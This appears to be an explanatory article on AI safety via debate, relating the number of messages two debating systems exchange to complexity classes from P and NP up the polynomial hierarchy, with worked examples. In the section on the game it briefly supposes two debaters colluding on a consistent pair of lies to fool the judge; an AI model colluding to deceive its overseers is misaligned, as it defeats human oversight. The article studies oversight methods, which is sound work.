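# How the number of turns in an AI safety debate sets the class of questions it can decide

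## The judge, the debaters and how the length of a debate is counted

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two systems argue against each other, a person decides which argued better, and the systems learn from the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They also drew a parallel with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In this parallel, the number of statements the debaters make determines which questions a debate can settle, and each added statement gives a class of questions that contains the previous one.

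### The game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making statements up to some limit, after which the judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical paper, the first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge rules in its favour, and the second's is one minus that probability. Irving and colleagues considered paying both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it. Nobody has a definition of honesty to give the judge in advance, so two debaters who could both win might agree on a consistent pair of lies.

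The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the month, or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

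All possible statements, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on form a tree, and a debate follows a single path from the root to a leaf. The hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can watch one game between two professionals and judge which is probably stronger. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can give its answer without one.

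### Replacing the person with an algorithm

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, because nobody can prove a theorem about what a person will believe. H takes the question and what the debaters wrote as input and outputs 1 or 0. It makes no errors in its computation, but the number of steps it takes must be polynomial in the size of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing time.

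The size of a question, usually called n, is the number of symbols needed to write it down. For a question about a number, n is the count of the number's digits, not its value. A 60-digit binary numeral already denotes a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ.

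When n = 1,000, n² is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. A laptop can do a million steps almost instantly. *Intractability*, a chapter of Princeton's online algorithms textbook, describes a hypothetical in which every electron in the universe is a supercomputer that runs for the universe's whole lifetime. By the chapter's figures, they would complete about 10¹⁰⁸ steps in total, far fewer than 2ⁿ.

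The line between polynomial and exponential time is only a rough guide to which algorithms are practical. Aaronson (2011) concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though only the second counts as efficient. Theorists keep the distinction because it has matched practical experience well and hardly depends on the type of computer or how the input is encoded. Another reason is that a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another polynomial-time algorithm still runs in polynomial time. A judge can therefore parse a transcript, check some arithmetic in it and look up a rule while staying within polynomial time. But polynomial time overstates what a person can do in an afternoon, since it also allows a judge who needs n¹⁰⁰ steps.

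### Yes-or-no questions and what it means to decide them

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, and it classifies them by family. A single question such as "Is 91 prime?" has no interesting complexity, since a program could just store the answer, but the family of questions "Is x prime?", asked of every whole number x, does. Theorists identify a family with the set of cases where the answer is yes, and a complexity class is a set of families that can be solved with a given resource. The class P contains the families that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer without help. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena showed in a 2004 paper that primality is one of them. "The questions in P" is the usual shorthand for questions that belong to these families.

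Yes-or-no questions simplify the game because Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no, so neither has to choose an answer. Alice wins if H outputs 1, and Bob wins if it outputs 0. The holiday question then has to take a form like "Is Alaska the best destination?"

Now suppose that both debaters play optimally: each always makes a winning move when one exists, whatever it costs to find. This assumption does a great deal of work, because it removes the debaters from the description. If Alice makes a single statement x about a question q, Alice wins exactly when there is an x for which H(q, x) = 1. Whether Alice is clever enough to find it no longer comes into the matter. Logicians write "there is an x" as ∃x. If Bob then replies with y, Alice's x is a winning move only if H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y Bob could write, and "for every y" is ∀y. So a statement by Alice followed by one from Bob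 comes out as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

and longer debates add further symbols in alternation. Lecture notes from UMass Amherst call the two players E and A, for "exists" and "all", and treat the truth of the formula and the existence of a winning strategy for E as one and the same thing.

The order of the symbols matters. Suppose each debater writes one bit, and the judge rules for Alice if the bits differ and for Bob if they match. Whoever writes second can always win, because Bob can copy Alice's bit and Alice can write the opposite of Bob's. The judge and the available moves are the same in either order, so the result depends only on who can read the other's bit before writing.

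A debate *decides* a family of questions if the side with the truth can always force a win. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* requires that the player arguing for yes can force that verdict exactly when the answer is yes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) requires that the honest side can force the correct outcome against any strategy of the dishonest side. These conditions are equivalent because either Alice or Bob can always force a win. If Alice has no statement that beats every reply, then each of her statements has a reply that beats it, and Bob will find that reply. Both definitions therefore only need to require that the side that can force a win is the correct one.

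*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) defines a strategy as a full list of responses to everything the opponent might argue. Playing one strategy against another produces one transcript, which is all the judge sees. To force a win, however, a strategy must win in every transcript that any opponent could bring about. A debate that the honest side wins 95 times in 100 therefore does not decide a question in this sense.

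The definition also leaves the choice of judge open. The main theorem of Irving and colleagues starts from a family of questions, for which one *can choose* a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answers. The judge for a dispute over counting primes checks sums and tests one number for primality, and the judge for a dispute over Go checks the rules and counts the score. With real people, the judge and their habits of judgement are already given, and one has to find out which questions that judge can settle.

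### Three lengths

Condon and colleagues use separate symbols for three measures of a debate's length. The number of strings the players write in turn is g(n), the length of each string is f(n), and the number of bits the judge reads is q(n). Their paper opens with a voter too busy to catch more than a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. That debate may run all evening, but q(n) is still small because the voter hears so little of it.

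The number of statements determines a debate's complexity class. In the standard results, the length of each statement and the total length must stay polynomial in n, so that a judge who reads everything can finish in polynomial time. How much the judge reads can vary independently of the number and length of the statements. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at once. They observe that the theoretical result still holds as long as each statement is of polynomial size, but worry that real people might judge worse under this restriction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a measure that counts only the bits the judge inspects and places no limit on how much the debaters write.

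Papers on debate use the word "round" in different ways. Irving and colleagues count one statement by one side as a round, so Alice's "Alaska" followed by Bob's "Bali" is a two round debate, but a page later they use "a single round of the debate game" to mean an entire debate. For Condon and colleagues, a round is one player's string. Drucker measures a debate in turns and then calls a debate with k turns a k-round debate. In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a round is a pair of one-bit statements, one from each side, so k rounds contain 2k statements. A reader who applies one paper's round count to another paper's theorem can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

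The safe unit for measuring a debate's length is the *message*, which is one statement by one debater that the other can read before replying. A *round* is one statement from each debater. If Alice makes two statements in a row, they count as one message, because she could have written both at once. An opening answer counts as a message only if the debater chose it. In the holiday debate, "Alaska" counts because Alice could have named any place and Bob can respond to her choice. When the rules assign Alice to yes and Bob to no, announcing those positions doesn't count because it adds no information.

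### The table of 2018

Irving and colleagues' claim fits in a small table, where each "step" is one message and Alice goes first.

| Steps | Formula | Complexity class | Machine-learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n round games |
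| polynomial in the size of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | variable round games |

NP is the class of questions where a yes answer has a short proof that the judge can check. Σ₂P and ΣₙP are levels two and n of the polynomial hierarchy, and PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The number of messages in the fourth row is the same for questions of any size, while the number in the last row may grow with the size of the question.

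The first three columns are mathematics, most of it much older than AI safety. Drucker credits the result for a fixed number of messages essentially to Stockmeyer and Wrathall, and the result for a polynomial number to Chandra and Stockmeyer, all in work from 1976. The 2018 paper added the last column and the proposal to train machines by having them play the game.

That column compares how much help each training method gets from a supervisor. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers and the system learns to reproduce them, so it cannot go beyond what people can already answer, except by smoothing out random errors. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and a person scores the attempt. In the paper's example of a robot doing a backflip, a person may be unable to demonstrate the movement but still recognise a good one. From two steps on, an opponent can point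 out a flaw that the person would have missed. Training then works by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. DeepMind trained AlphaZero to superhuman strength at Go this way, so on this reading AlphaZero is already a debater, and the rules of Go serve as the judge.

The pairing is suggestive, but no theorem supports it. "There is an x" is true or false regardless of whether anyone ever finds x, whereas a reinforcement learner that never happens on a good attempt has nothing to learn from. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and write that they do not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in principle, the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them could set the limit, rather than the weakness of the supervisor. They also list the error-free judge and the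 debaters' unlimited computing power among the simplifications that better theory should replace. Every formula in the table also depends on optimal play. In its announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI wrote that self-play had worked well in Go and other games, but that there was no theoretical guarantee that debaters trained that way would reach optimal play.

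## Debates of one message and of two

### One message

The shortest debate that contains any argument consists of one message from Alice, which the judge checks. Such a debate can decide exactly the questions in NP. More precisely, a family of questions belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time judge H for which the answer to q is yes exactly when H(q, x) = 1 for some string x of polynomial length. Theorists call such an x a *witness*.

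The standard example is satisfiability. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take

(a or b) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c).

Alice writes "a true, b false, c true". The judge checks each bracket. The first holds because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false, so H outputs 1. The judge doesn't need to know how Alice found these values or whether others would also work. With three variables, the judge could have tried all eight assignments. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, but the witness is only 300 bits long and the judge can still check it in one pass through the formula.

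Many practical questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to search, but a judge who receives 300 names only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

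Adding two more brackets to the formula, (not-a or b) and (a or not-b), forces a and b to have the same value, and none of the eight assignments then satisfies it. Alice loses whatever she writes, which is the right result, but the judge has seen only one of the eight assignments fail. A "no" is therefore reliable only if we assume that Alice would have written a satisfying assignment if there were one. A "yes" needs no such assumption, because a satisfying assignment proves the case even if a weak Alice finds it by luck.

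So a lone advocate for yes cannot, in general, prove no, although this particular formula has a short refutation. Since a and b are equal, the first bracket makes both true, the second then makes c true, and the third makes c false. But no known style of argument stays polynomial in length for every unsatisfiable formula.

The definition also requires the judge, H, to reject every possible x when the answer is no, however persuasive x is. If even one string fools H, an Alice who always finds a winning move will find it. Satisfiability meets this requirement because H only has to substitute the values and compute the result.

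### One message from the other side

If Bob instead writes the only message, the answer is yes exactly when H(q, y) = 1 for every y he could write. The questions this debate decides form the class coNP. Rothe's lecture slides *Cryptocomplexity II* (2024) define NP as P with a length-limited "there is" in front, and coNP as P with a length-limited "for all" in front.

Whether a formula is false under every assignment is a coNP question. Bob refutes a "yes" by writing down a satisfying assignment, which the judge checks as before. The judge now has proof when the verdict is "no", but a "yes" shows only that Bob did not produce such an assignment.

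*Computational Complexity*, a draft textbook (Arora and Barak, 2007), states the common belief that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that a polynomial-time judge could check. Nobody has proved that they differ. A proof would also settle P versus NP, which asks whether every question in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. If P equalled NP, then coNP would equal NP too, because an algorithm that answers a question can answer the opposite question by flipping its output. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity post.

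Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds that P and NP differ at 96%. Aaronson had lowered the estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The refutation means that finding a witness is easier than most theorists had assumed, but no one has a polynomial-time method, and the one-message result assumes that Alice can find one.

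### Adding a reply

For some questions, the judge cannot tell whether Alice's message is good, but an opponent can show when it is bad. These questions make up Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In Arora and Barak's definition, the answer to q is yes exactly when there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Suppose we are given a computer program, an input length m and a time limit t, and the question is whether a shorter program would give the same output on every input of m bits. Alice writes a shorter program. Bob writes an input on which he says the two programs differ. The judge checks that Alice's program is shorter, then runs both programs on Bob's input for at most t steps each, recording the output as "none" if a program is still running at the limit. Alice wins if the outputs match.

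Suppose the inputs are four bits long and the original program is "If the first bit is 1 and the second is 1, output 1. If the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, output 1. Otherwise output the third bit." Alice offers the shorter program "If the first bit is 1, output 1. Otherwise output the third bit." The two programs agree on all 16 inputs, so Bob can't give a counterexample. If Alice had offered the even shorter program "Output the first bit", Bob would have answered with 0010. The judge would then run both programs on that input and see that the original outputs 1 and Alice's outputs 0.

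The input length m and the time limit t both have to stay polynomial in the size of the question. Otherwise, a question could use ten digits to set m to one billion, and Bob would have to write a billion bits. Without a time limit, the judge might wait forever for a program that never stops.

Without Bob, and with inputs 100 bits long, the judge can confirm that Alice's program is shorter and try it on a few inputs. But there are about 10³⁰ inputs, and a program that is wrong on only one of them would pass almost any such test. Alice could attach a proof that the programs agree, which would take only a couple of lines for the four-bit example. In general, though, whether two programs agree on every input is a coNP question. Even when Alice's program is just "Output 0", she has to prove that the original never outputs 1. If the original evaluates a Boolean formula, that means proving the formula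 unsatisfiable. If NP and coNP differ, she cannot always do this in one message of polynomial length.

Bob would do no better alone, because to prove that no shorter program works he would need a counterexample for each one. If the original is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ shorter strings. In the debate, he only has to give a counterexample for the program Alice chose.

The drawback is that neither verdict now proves the answer by itself. A "yes" means that Bob found no input on which the programs differ, and a "no" means that the program Alice picked was faulty. If Bob searches badly, a program with a rare bug passes as equivalent. If Alice searches badly, the judge concludes that a program can't be shortened when it can. Assuming optimal play rules out both errors.

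Level two includes everything that one message can decide. A judge who ignores Bob's message can decide any question in NP, and a judge who ignores Alice's can decide any question in coNP.

### Finding the best of many options

The holiday debate has the same structure. Alice names a destination x, Bob names a destination y, and the judge decides whether x is at least as good as y. Irving and colleagues point out that two messages are enough to find the best destination if the judge can rank any two. If Alice names anything less than the best, Bob can win by naming something better, so her only winning move is to name the best. A judge working alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best of 1,000 destinations, but in this debate the judge makes only one.

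We learn from this debate which destination Alice names. We learn nothing from her winning, because a finite list always has a best entry and an optimal Alice will always name it. This requires the judge's rankings to be consistent. If a judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Crete to Bali and Alaska to Crete, none of the three is best, and Bob can beat whichever one Alice picks.

The number of messages depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "Is Alaska the best destination?", Alice has no destination to choose. The debate then consists only of Bob's counterexample, so the question has the one-message form of coNP.

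The argument also fails when the judge can't rank the two places correctly. A judge who has forgotten about the passport may think Bali is obviously better than Alaska. If the debate stopped after two messages, Bob would then win with a place the traveller can't get to in time. Alice's objection about the passport is a third message, and it adds another "there is" to the formula.

### Who speaks first

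Suppose the judge in the program debate stays the same but Bob has to write first. If Bob names the input 0010, Alice only needs a shorter program that is right on that input, such as "Output 1". She can win this way whether or not the original program has a shorter equivalent, so the debate no longer decides that question. Bob's reply was useful only because he could read Alice's program before choosing the input.

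Questions that suit this order make up the class Π₂P, in which the answer is yes exactly when for every y there is an x with H(q, x, y) = 1. One example is "Is this program already as short as possible?" Bob, who argues for no, proposes a shorter program, and Alice replies with an input on which it fails. This is the earlier debate with the sides exchanged. In general, the negation of a Σ₂P question is a Π₂P question, and vice versa.

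*Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002), a catalogue of problems at level two and above, includes a colouring problem that makes a natural game with Bob going first. The players have three colours and a network of points joined by lines. Bob colours the points that have only one line, in any way he likes. Alice then has to colour the rest so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The question is whether she can do so for every choice Bob might make, and her colouring has to depend on his.

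For some questions, the order of the messages makes no difference. One is whether the largest group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other has exactly 300 members. Alice names 300 mutual friends, and Bob tries to name 301. Neither gains anything by reading the other's list, so the question belongs to both Σ₂P and Π₂P. Arora and Barak say the same of the largest set of points in a network with no lines between them. They add that one message doesn't seem to be enough, because Alice's list shows that the largest group has at least 300 members but not that it has no more.

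### A complete problem for level two

Shortening problems have been part of this theory from the beginning. Versions of "find the smallest circuit that computes the same function" inspired Meyer and Stockmeyer to define the hierarchy in the early 1970s, as Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, recounts. One version is known to be among the hardest questions at level two. It concerns formulas in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, which are lists of cases joined by "or", where each case joins variables or their negations by "and". The four-bit program above computes

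(a and b) or (a and not-b) or c,

where a, b and c mean that the first, second and third bits are 1. This formula mentions variables five times, and the equivalent formula "a or c" mentions them twice. The problem, Min DNF, is to decide whether a given DNF formula has an equivalent DNF formula with at most k mentions. Umans proved in 1998 that it is *complete* for Σ₂P.

Min DNF is complete for Σ₂P, which means that it is in Σ₂P and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any question in Σ₂P into a Min DNF question with the same answer. It is in Σ₂P because Alice can write the smaller formula and Bob can write any values on which the two formulas differ. The translation lets the debaters turn any question that two messages can settle, with Alice first, into an argument over the size of a formula. It also means that if Alice could always prove her case about Min DNF in a single message,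 she could do so for every question at level two. Those questions include unsatisfiability, so NP and coNP would be equal.

Small changes to the problem make completeness harder to prove. Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook listed the question as open for formulas of any form, rather than just DNF, and Buchfuhrer and Umans settled it only in 2008, in a weaker sense. Their translation cannot produce a single equivalent question, because it must first find the minimum size of one formula and then use that number to pose another question. Arora and Barak expect the problem of deciding whether a DNF formula is already as small as possible to be complete for Π₂P, but they report this only as a conjecture.

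Completeness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case. Buchfuhrer notes that chip designers routinely minimise fairly large circuits with rules of thumb, so a debater might well find good moves in the cases that come up in practice.

The level also depends on how the question describes the function. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues study the case in which the question includes a truth table, which lists the function's output for every possible input. Finding a small DNF formula is then only NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest questions in NP, and one message is enough. The judge has time to check Alice's formula against every row, because the time limit grows with the length of the question, including the table. A table for 20 variables has about a million rows, and one for 100 variables is too long to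 write down. If the question describes the function with a short formula instead, the judge needs Bob to point to an input for which Alice's formula gives the wrong output.

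## Debates with any fixed number of messages

In a two-message debate, Alice commits to a position and Bob attacks it. A third message lets her respond to the attack he chose, which some questions seem to require.

Suppose a workshop must buy its machines today, knowing that a few of them may break down before the next orders are due. Is there a set of machines within the budget such that for every breakdown there is a workable schedule? Alice names a set of machines x, Bob names the machines y that fail, and Alice writes a schedule z for the rest. The judge adds up the prices, counts the failures and checks the schedule against the deadlines. The answer is yes exactly when

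∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1.

A large workshop has far too many sets, breakdowns and schedules to list, but one of each fits into three short messages.

### Solving a small game from the end

The following case is small enough to solve by hand. The workshop must finish an order for chairs and an order for tables in a five-hour day. Each order takes two hours, and switching a machine between products takes one hour. The red machine starts the day set up for chairs and the blue one for tables, while the green one can only make chairs. The workshop can afford red and blue or red and green, and exactly one of the two machines it buys will fail. In the table, 1 means that the surviving machine finishes both orders in time.

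| Machines bought | Machine that fails | Chairs first | Tables first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Red | 0 | 1 |
| Red and blue | Blue | 1 | 0 |
| Red and green | Red | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | Green | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, only the blue machine is left. It can make the tables, change over and make the chairs in exactly five hours. Starting with the chairs would need two changeovers and take six hours.

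We can find the winner by working backward from the last choice. Alice makes that choice, so a row is worth 1 if it contains a 1. The four rows are worth 1, 1, 0 and 1. Bob chooses between the two rows for the machines Alice bought, so each purchase is worth the lower of its two rows. Buying red and blue is worth 1, and buying red and green is worth 0 because Bob will break the red machine. Alice makes the first choice and takes the higher value, which is 1, so the answer is yes.

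Now suppose Alice had to write the schedule before Bob named the breakdown. With red and blue, "chairs first" fails if the red machine breaks and "tables first" fails if the blue one does. She would lose, and the verdict would be wrong. This doesn't prove that three messages are more powerful than two in general, since a different judge, reading different messages, might settle the same question in two. (In a case this small the judge could fill in the table alone.)

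### The definition of level k

Let k be a fixed whole number. A family of questions belongs to ΣₖP if there are a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial p such that, for every question q of size n, the answer is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … Qxₖ H(q, x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = 1.

Each xᵢ is a string of at most p(n) symbols. The quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all") alternate, so the last one, Q, is ∃ when k is odd and ∀ when k is even. ΠₖP is defined the same way, except that its formula starts with ∀. When k = 0, there are no messages and both classes are P. The workshop question is in Σ₃P.

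The number of messages, k, is fixed for all sizes of a problem. If k is three, three messages must be enough for a workshop with ten machines and for one with ten thousand. The polynomial hierarchy (PH) is the union of all the levels, so a family of questions belongs to PH if some fixed k, however large, is enough for every question in the family.

Meyer and Stockmeyer originally defined each level using the one below it, in a 1972 paper on the difficulty of comparing regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings). Level k + 1 contains the questions whose yes answers have a short witness that a judge can check using a black box that instantly answers level-k questions. Stockmeyer and Wrathall showed in 1976 that the formulas with alternating symbols describe the same classes.

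Every level contains both classes of the level below it, as level two does, because the judge can ignore the first or last message.

Each level also has complete problems. One for level k is a game on a Boolean formula whose variables are divided into k groups. Alice sets the variables in the first group, Bob sets those in the second, and they continue alternating until every group is set. Alice wins if the formula is true. Deciding whether she can force a win is complete for ΣₖP, because any polynomial-time judge's computation can be rewritten as a Boolean formula of polynomial size.

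### Why k messages decide exactly level k

A family of questions belongs to ΣₖP exactly when some debate decides it with k alternating messages of polynomial length, where Alice writes first and a polynomial-time judge rules at the end. Both directions of the proof use the backward reasoning from the workshop table.

For a family in ΣₖP, let the judge be the H from its definition. After all k messages, Alice has won if H outputs 1. We then work backward one message at a time. Suppose that from every transcript of i messages, Alice can force a win exactly when the rest of the formula, from xᵢ₊₁ onwards, is true. Now consider a transcript of i − 1 messages.

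- If it is Alice's turn, she can force a win exactly when *some* xᵢ takes her to a winning position, which is what ∃xᵢ adds to the formula.
- If it is Bob's turn, she can force a win exactly when *every* xᵢ leaves her in a winning position, which is what ∀xᵢ adds.

After k steps back we reach the start of the debate, before any message has been written. From there, Alice can force a win exactly when the whole formula is true, which is when the answer is yes. If the formula is false, Bob can force the other verdict, because at each of his turns he has a message that keeps the rest of the formula false. The debate therefore decides every question in the family.

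For the other direction, we start with a debate that decides the family and construct a formula. The judge's verdict nearly gives us one, but a debate may have rules, such as a length limit or a ban on machines that exceed the budget, while ∃ and ∀ range over every string, including those that break the rules. We therefore define H to first check that both sides followed the rules, which must be checkable in polynomial time. If someone broke them, H decides against whoever did so first. Otherwise, H gives the original judge's verdict. This ensures that breaking a rule never helps. By the same backward reasoning, the formula built from H is true exactly when Alice can force a win. Since the debate decides the family, that is exactly when the answer is yes.

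If Bob writes first, the same proof gives ΠₖP.

The proof requires Alice's strategy to exist, but nobody has to write it down. If messages are 100 bits long, her strategy for a three-message debate contains a reply to each of about 10³⁰ possible attacks. This is one place where the result depends on the debaters having unlimited computing time.

### What follows if one extra message adds nothing

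The classes never shrink as k increases, but they might stop growing at some level. If ΣₖP = ΠₖP for some k ≥ 1, then every higher level also equals ΣₖP. Theorists call this a *collapse* to level k.

The workshop shows how the proof goes when k = 2. Once Alice has named the machines x, the question that remains is whether for every breakdown there is a workable schedule. This is a question about q and x together, and it belongs to Π₂P. If Σ₂P and Π₂P were equal, some other judge H′ could settle it with the symbols in the opposite order, as ∃u ∀v H′(q, x, u, v) = 1. The workshop question as a whole would become

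∃x ∃u ∀v H′(q, x, u, v) = 1.

Alice now writes x and u with nothing from Bob in between, so they count as one message. Two messages are enough.

The same steps work for any k where ΣₖP = ΠₖP. Removing the first ∃ from a Σₖ₊₁ formula leaves a Πₖ question. By that equality, we can rewrite it as a Σₖ question, which also begins with ∃, and merge the two ∃s into one. Hence Σₖ₊₁P = ΣₖP. Exchanging yes and no gives Πₖ₊₁P = ΠₖP, so the two classes at level k + 1 are also equal, and the same argument applies to every higher level.

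The polynomial hierarchy would also collapse to level k if ΣₖP = Σₖ₊₁P. Since Σₖ₊₁P contains ΠₖP, every question in ΠₖP would then be in ΣₖP, and exchanging yes and no shows that the two classes are equal. So if debates with three messages could decide no more questions than debates with two, no larger fixed number of messages would help either. However, the shorter debate might need a very different judge and very different messages, so a collapse would give no reason to think that a particular judge could manage with fewer messages.

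Each rewriting may make the messages longer. If each one squares their length, three rewritings turn n into n⁸. The length stays polynomial after any fixed number of rewritings, but the proof fails if that number grows with the question, so the theorem covers only debates with a fixed number of messages.

If P = NP, then coNP and every other level of the hierarchy would also equal P, and the judge could answer all of these questions without a debate. A proof that any two levels differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, so no such proof was publicly known.

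### Why theorists expect the levels to differ

Most theorists expect that no level equals the next. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that the majority view is likewise that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two informal reasons for this belief: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without success, and such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. The post describes the second reason as more compelling but presents neither as a proof.

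Similar reasoning applies at higher levels. If the hierarchy collapsed to level two, Alice could always replace "whatever breaks, I will find a schedule" with a single document, written in advance, in which Bob could find no fault. No one knows how to write such a document in general, and a method for any one Π₂P-complete problem would work for all of Π₂P. I'm not sure how much weight that deserves.

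Beliefs of this kind have been wrong before. In the late 1980s Immerman and Szelepcsényi independently showed that a similar hierarchy, for algorithms with only a logarithmic amount of memory, collapses to its first level. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof by Yupan Liu that when a quantum judge exchanges messages with a single prover, two messages can decide as much as three, or as any polynomial number. The result does not carry over to debate, because Liu's setting has no opponent and its judge uses chance.

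The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is weaker evidence for a collapse than it may seem. The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the algorithm gives no improvement for problems such as the Travelling Salesman, because translating them into satisfiability adds too many variables.

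None of the other AI-made proofs of 2026 settles the matter. Fortnow judges in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts brought P versus NP no closer to a solution. He also had the AI model Claude catalogue the release's theory results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and no title in it reports a separation or a collapse of the hierarchy.

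The November proofs that VP ≠ VNP are more relevant. They concern the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. By a theorem of Toda's, an algorithm that could compute permanents quickly could also decide every question in PH quickly, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent. But an ordinary algorithm can also work on individual bits, and whether one could compute permanents in polynomial time is still unknown. Even if none could, PH might collapse, since the permanent could be harder than every level of PH.

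Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that a proof now felt "not far", after OpenAI's model proved a lower bound on the amount of computation needed for matrix multiplication, a result he had expected to be almost as hard to prove. A week later, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he did not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and no good approach exists. But P ≠ NP would only show that a debate with one message can decide more questions than a debate with none. NP could still equal coNP, in which case adding messages after the first would not let a debate decide any more questions.

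### Judges who consult a black box

Theorists can prove that the levels differ if the judge has access to a suitable black box, called an *oracle*. The judge can give the box any string and get back one bit in a single step. The debaters know everything in the box, but the judge has time to look up only polynomially many entries. A *random oracle* is a box whose entries come from independent coin flips.

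In his 1986 thesis, Håstad proved that some box makes every level differ from the next. Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015) proved in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* that a random box does this with probability 1, so that level d + 1 contains questions that level d does not, for every d at once. With such a box, each added message lets debates decide questions they could not decide before.

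A result that holds with the box may not hold without it. A box that answers every PSPACE question would let the judge decide all of PH alone, so with that box the hierarchy collapses. Boxes can also separate two classes when one actually contains the other. For example, everything a quantum computer can decide in polynomial time can also be settled by a judge questioning a prover at random. *Open No More*, in Computational Complexity, describes a 2026 result by Bouland and colleagues, who constructed a box with which this is false.

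The random-box theorem is some evidence that the hierarchy's levels are distinct. Rossman and colleagues cite Book's result that if the hierarchy collapsed with a random box, it would also collapse without one, so the theorem ruled out one way the belief in distinct levels could have been proved wrong.

### From debates to circuits

The proofs about boxes turn debates into circuits, and the workshop table is a small example. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if all of them are. Alice's choices become OR gates because she needs only one winning option, while Bob's become AND gates because she has to win against all of his options. The table's eight entries feed four ORs (the schedules), which feed two ANDs (the breakdowns), which feed one OR (the purchase).

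Any debate can be turned into a circuit in the same way. A message of m bits becomes a layer of gates with 2ᵐ inputs each, so k messages give k layers. The judge is at the bottom and looks up a few bits in the box. We can write the judge's decision as either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. We choose the form whose top gates merge with the layer above, so the judge adds only one layer. A k-message debate therefore becomes a circuit of depth k + 1, however large the box is. Theorists call such circuits *constant-depth*.

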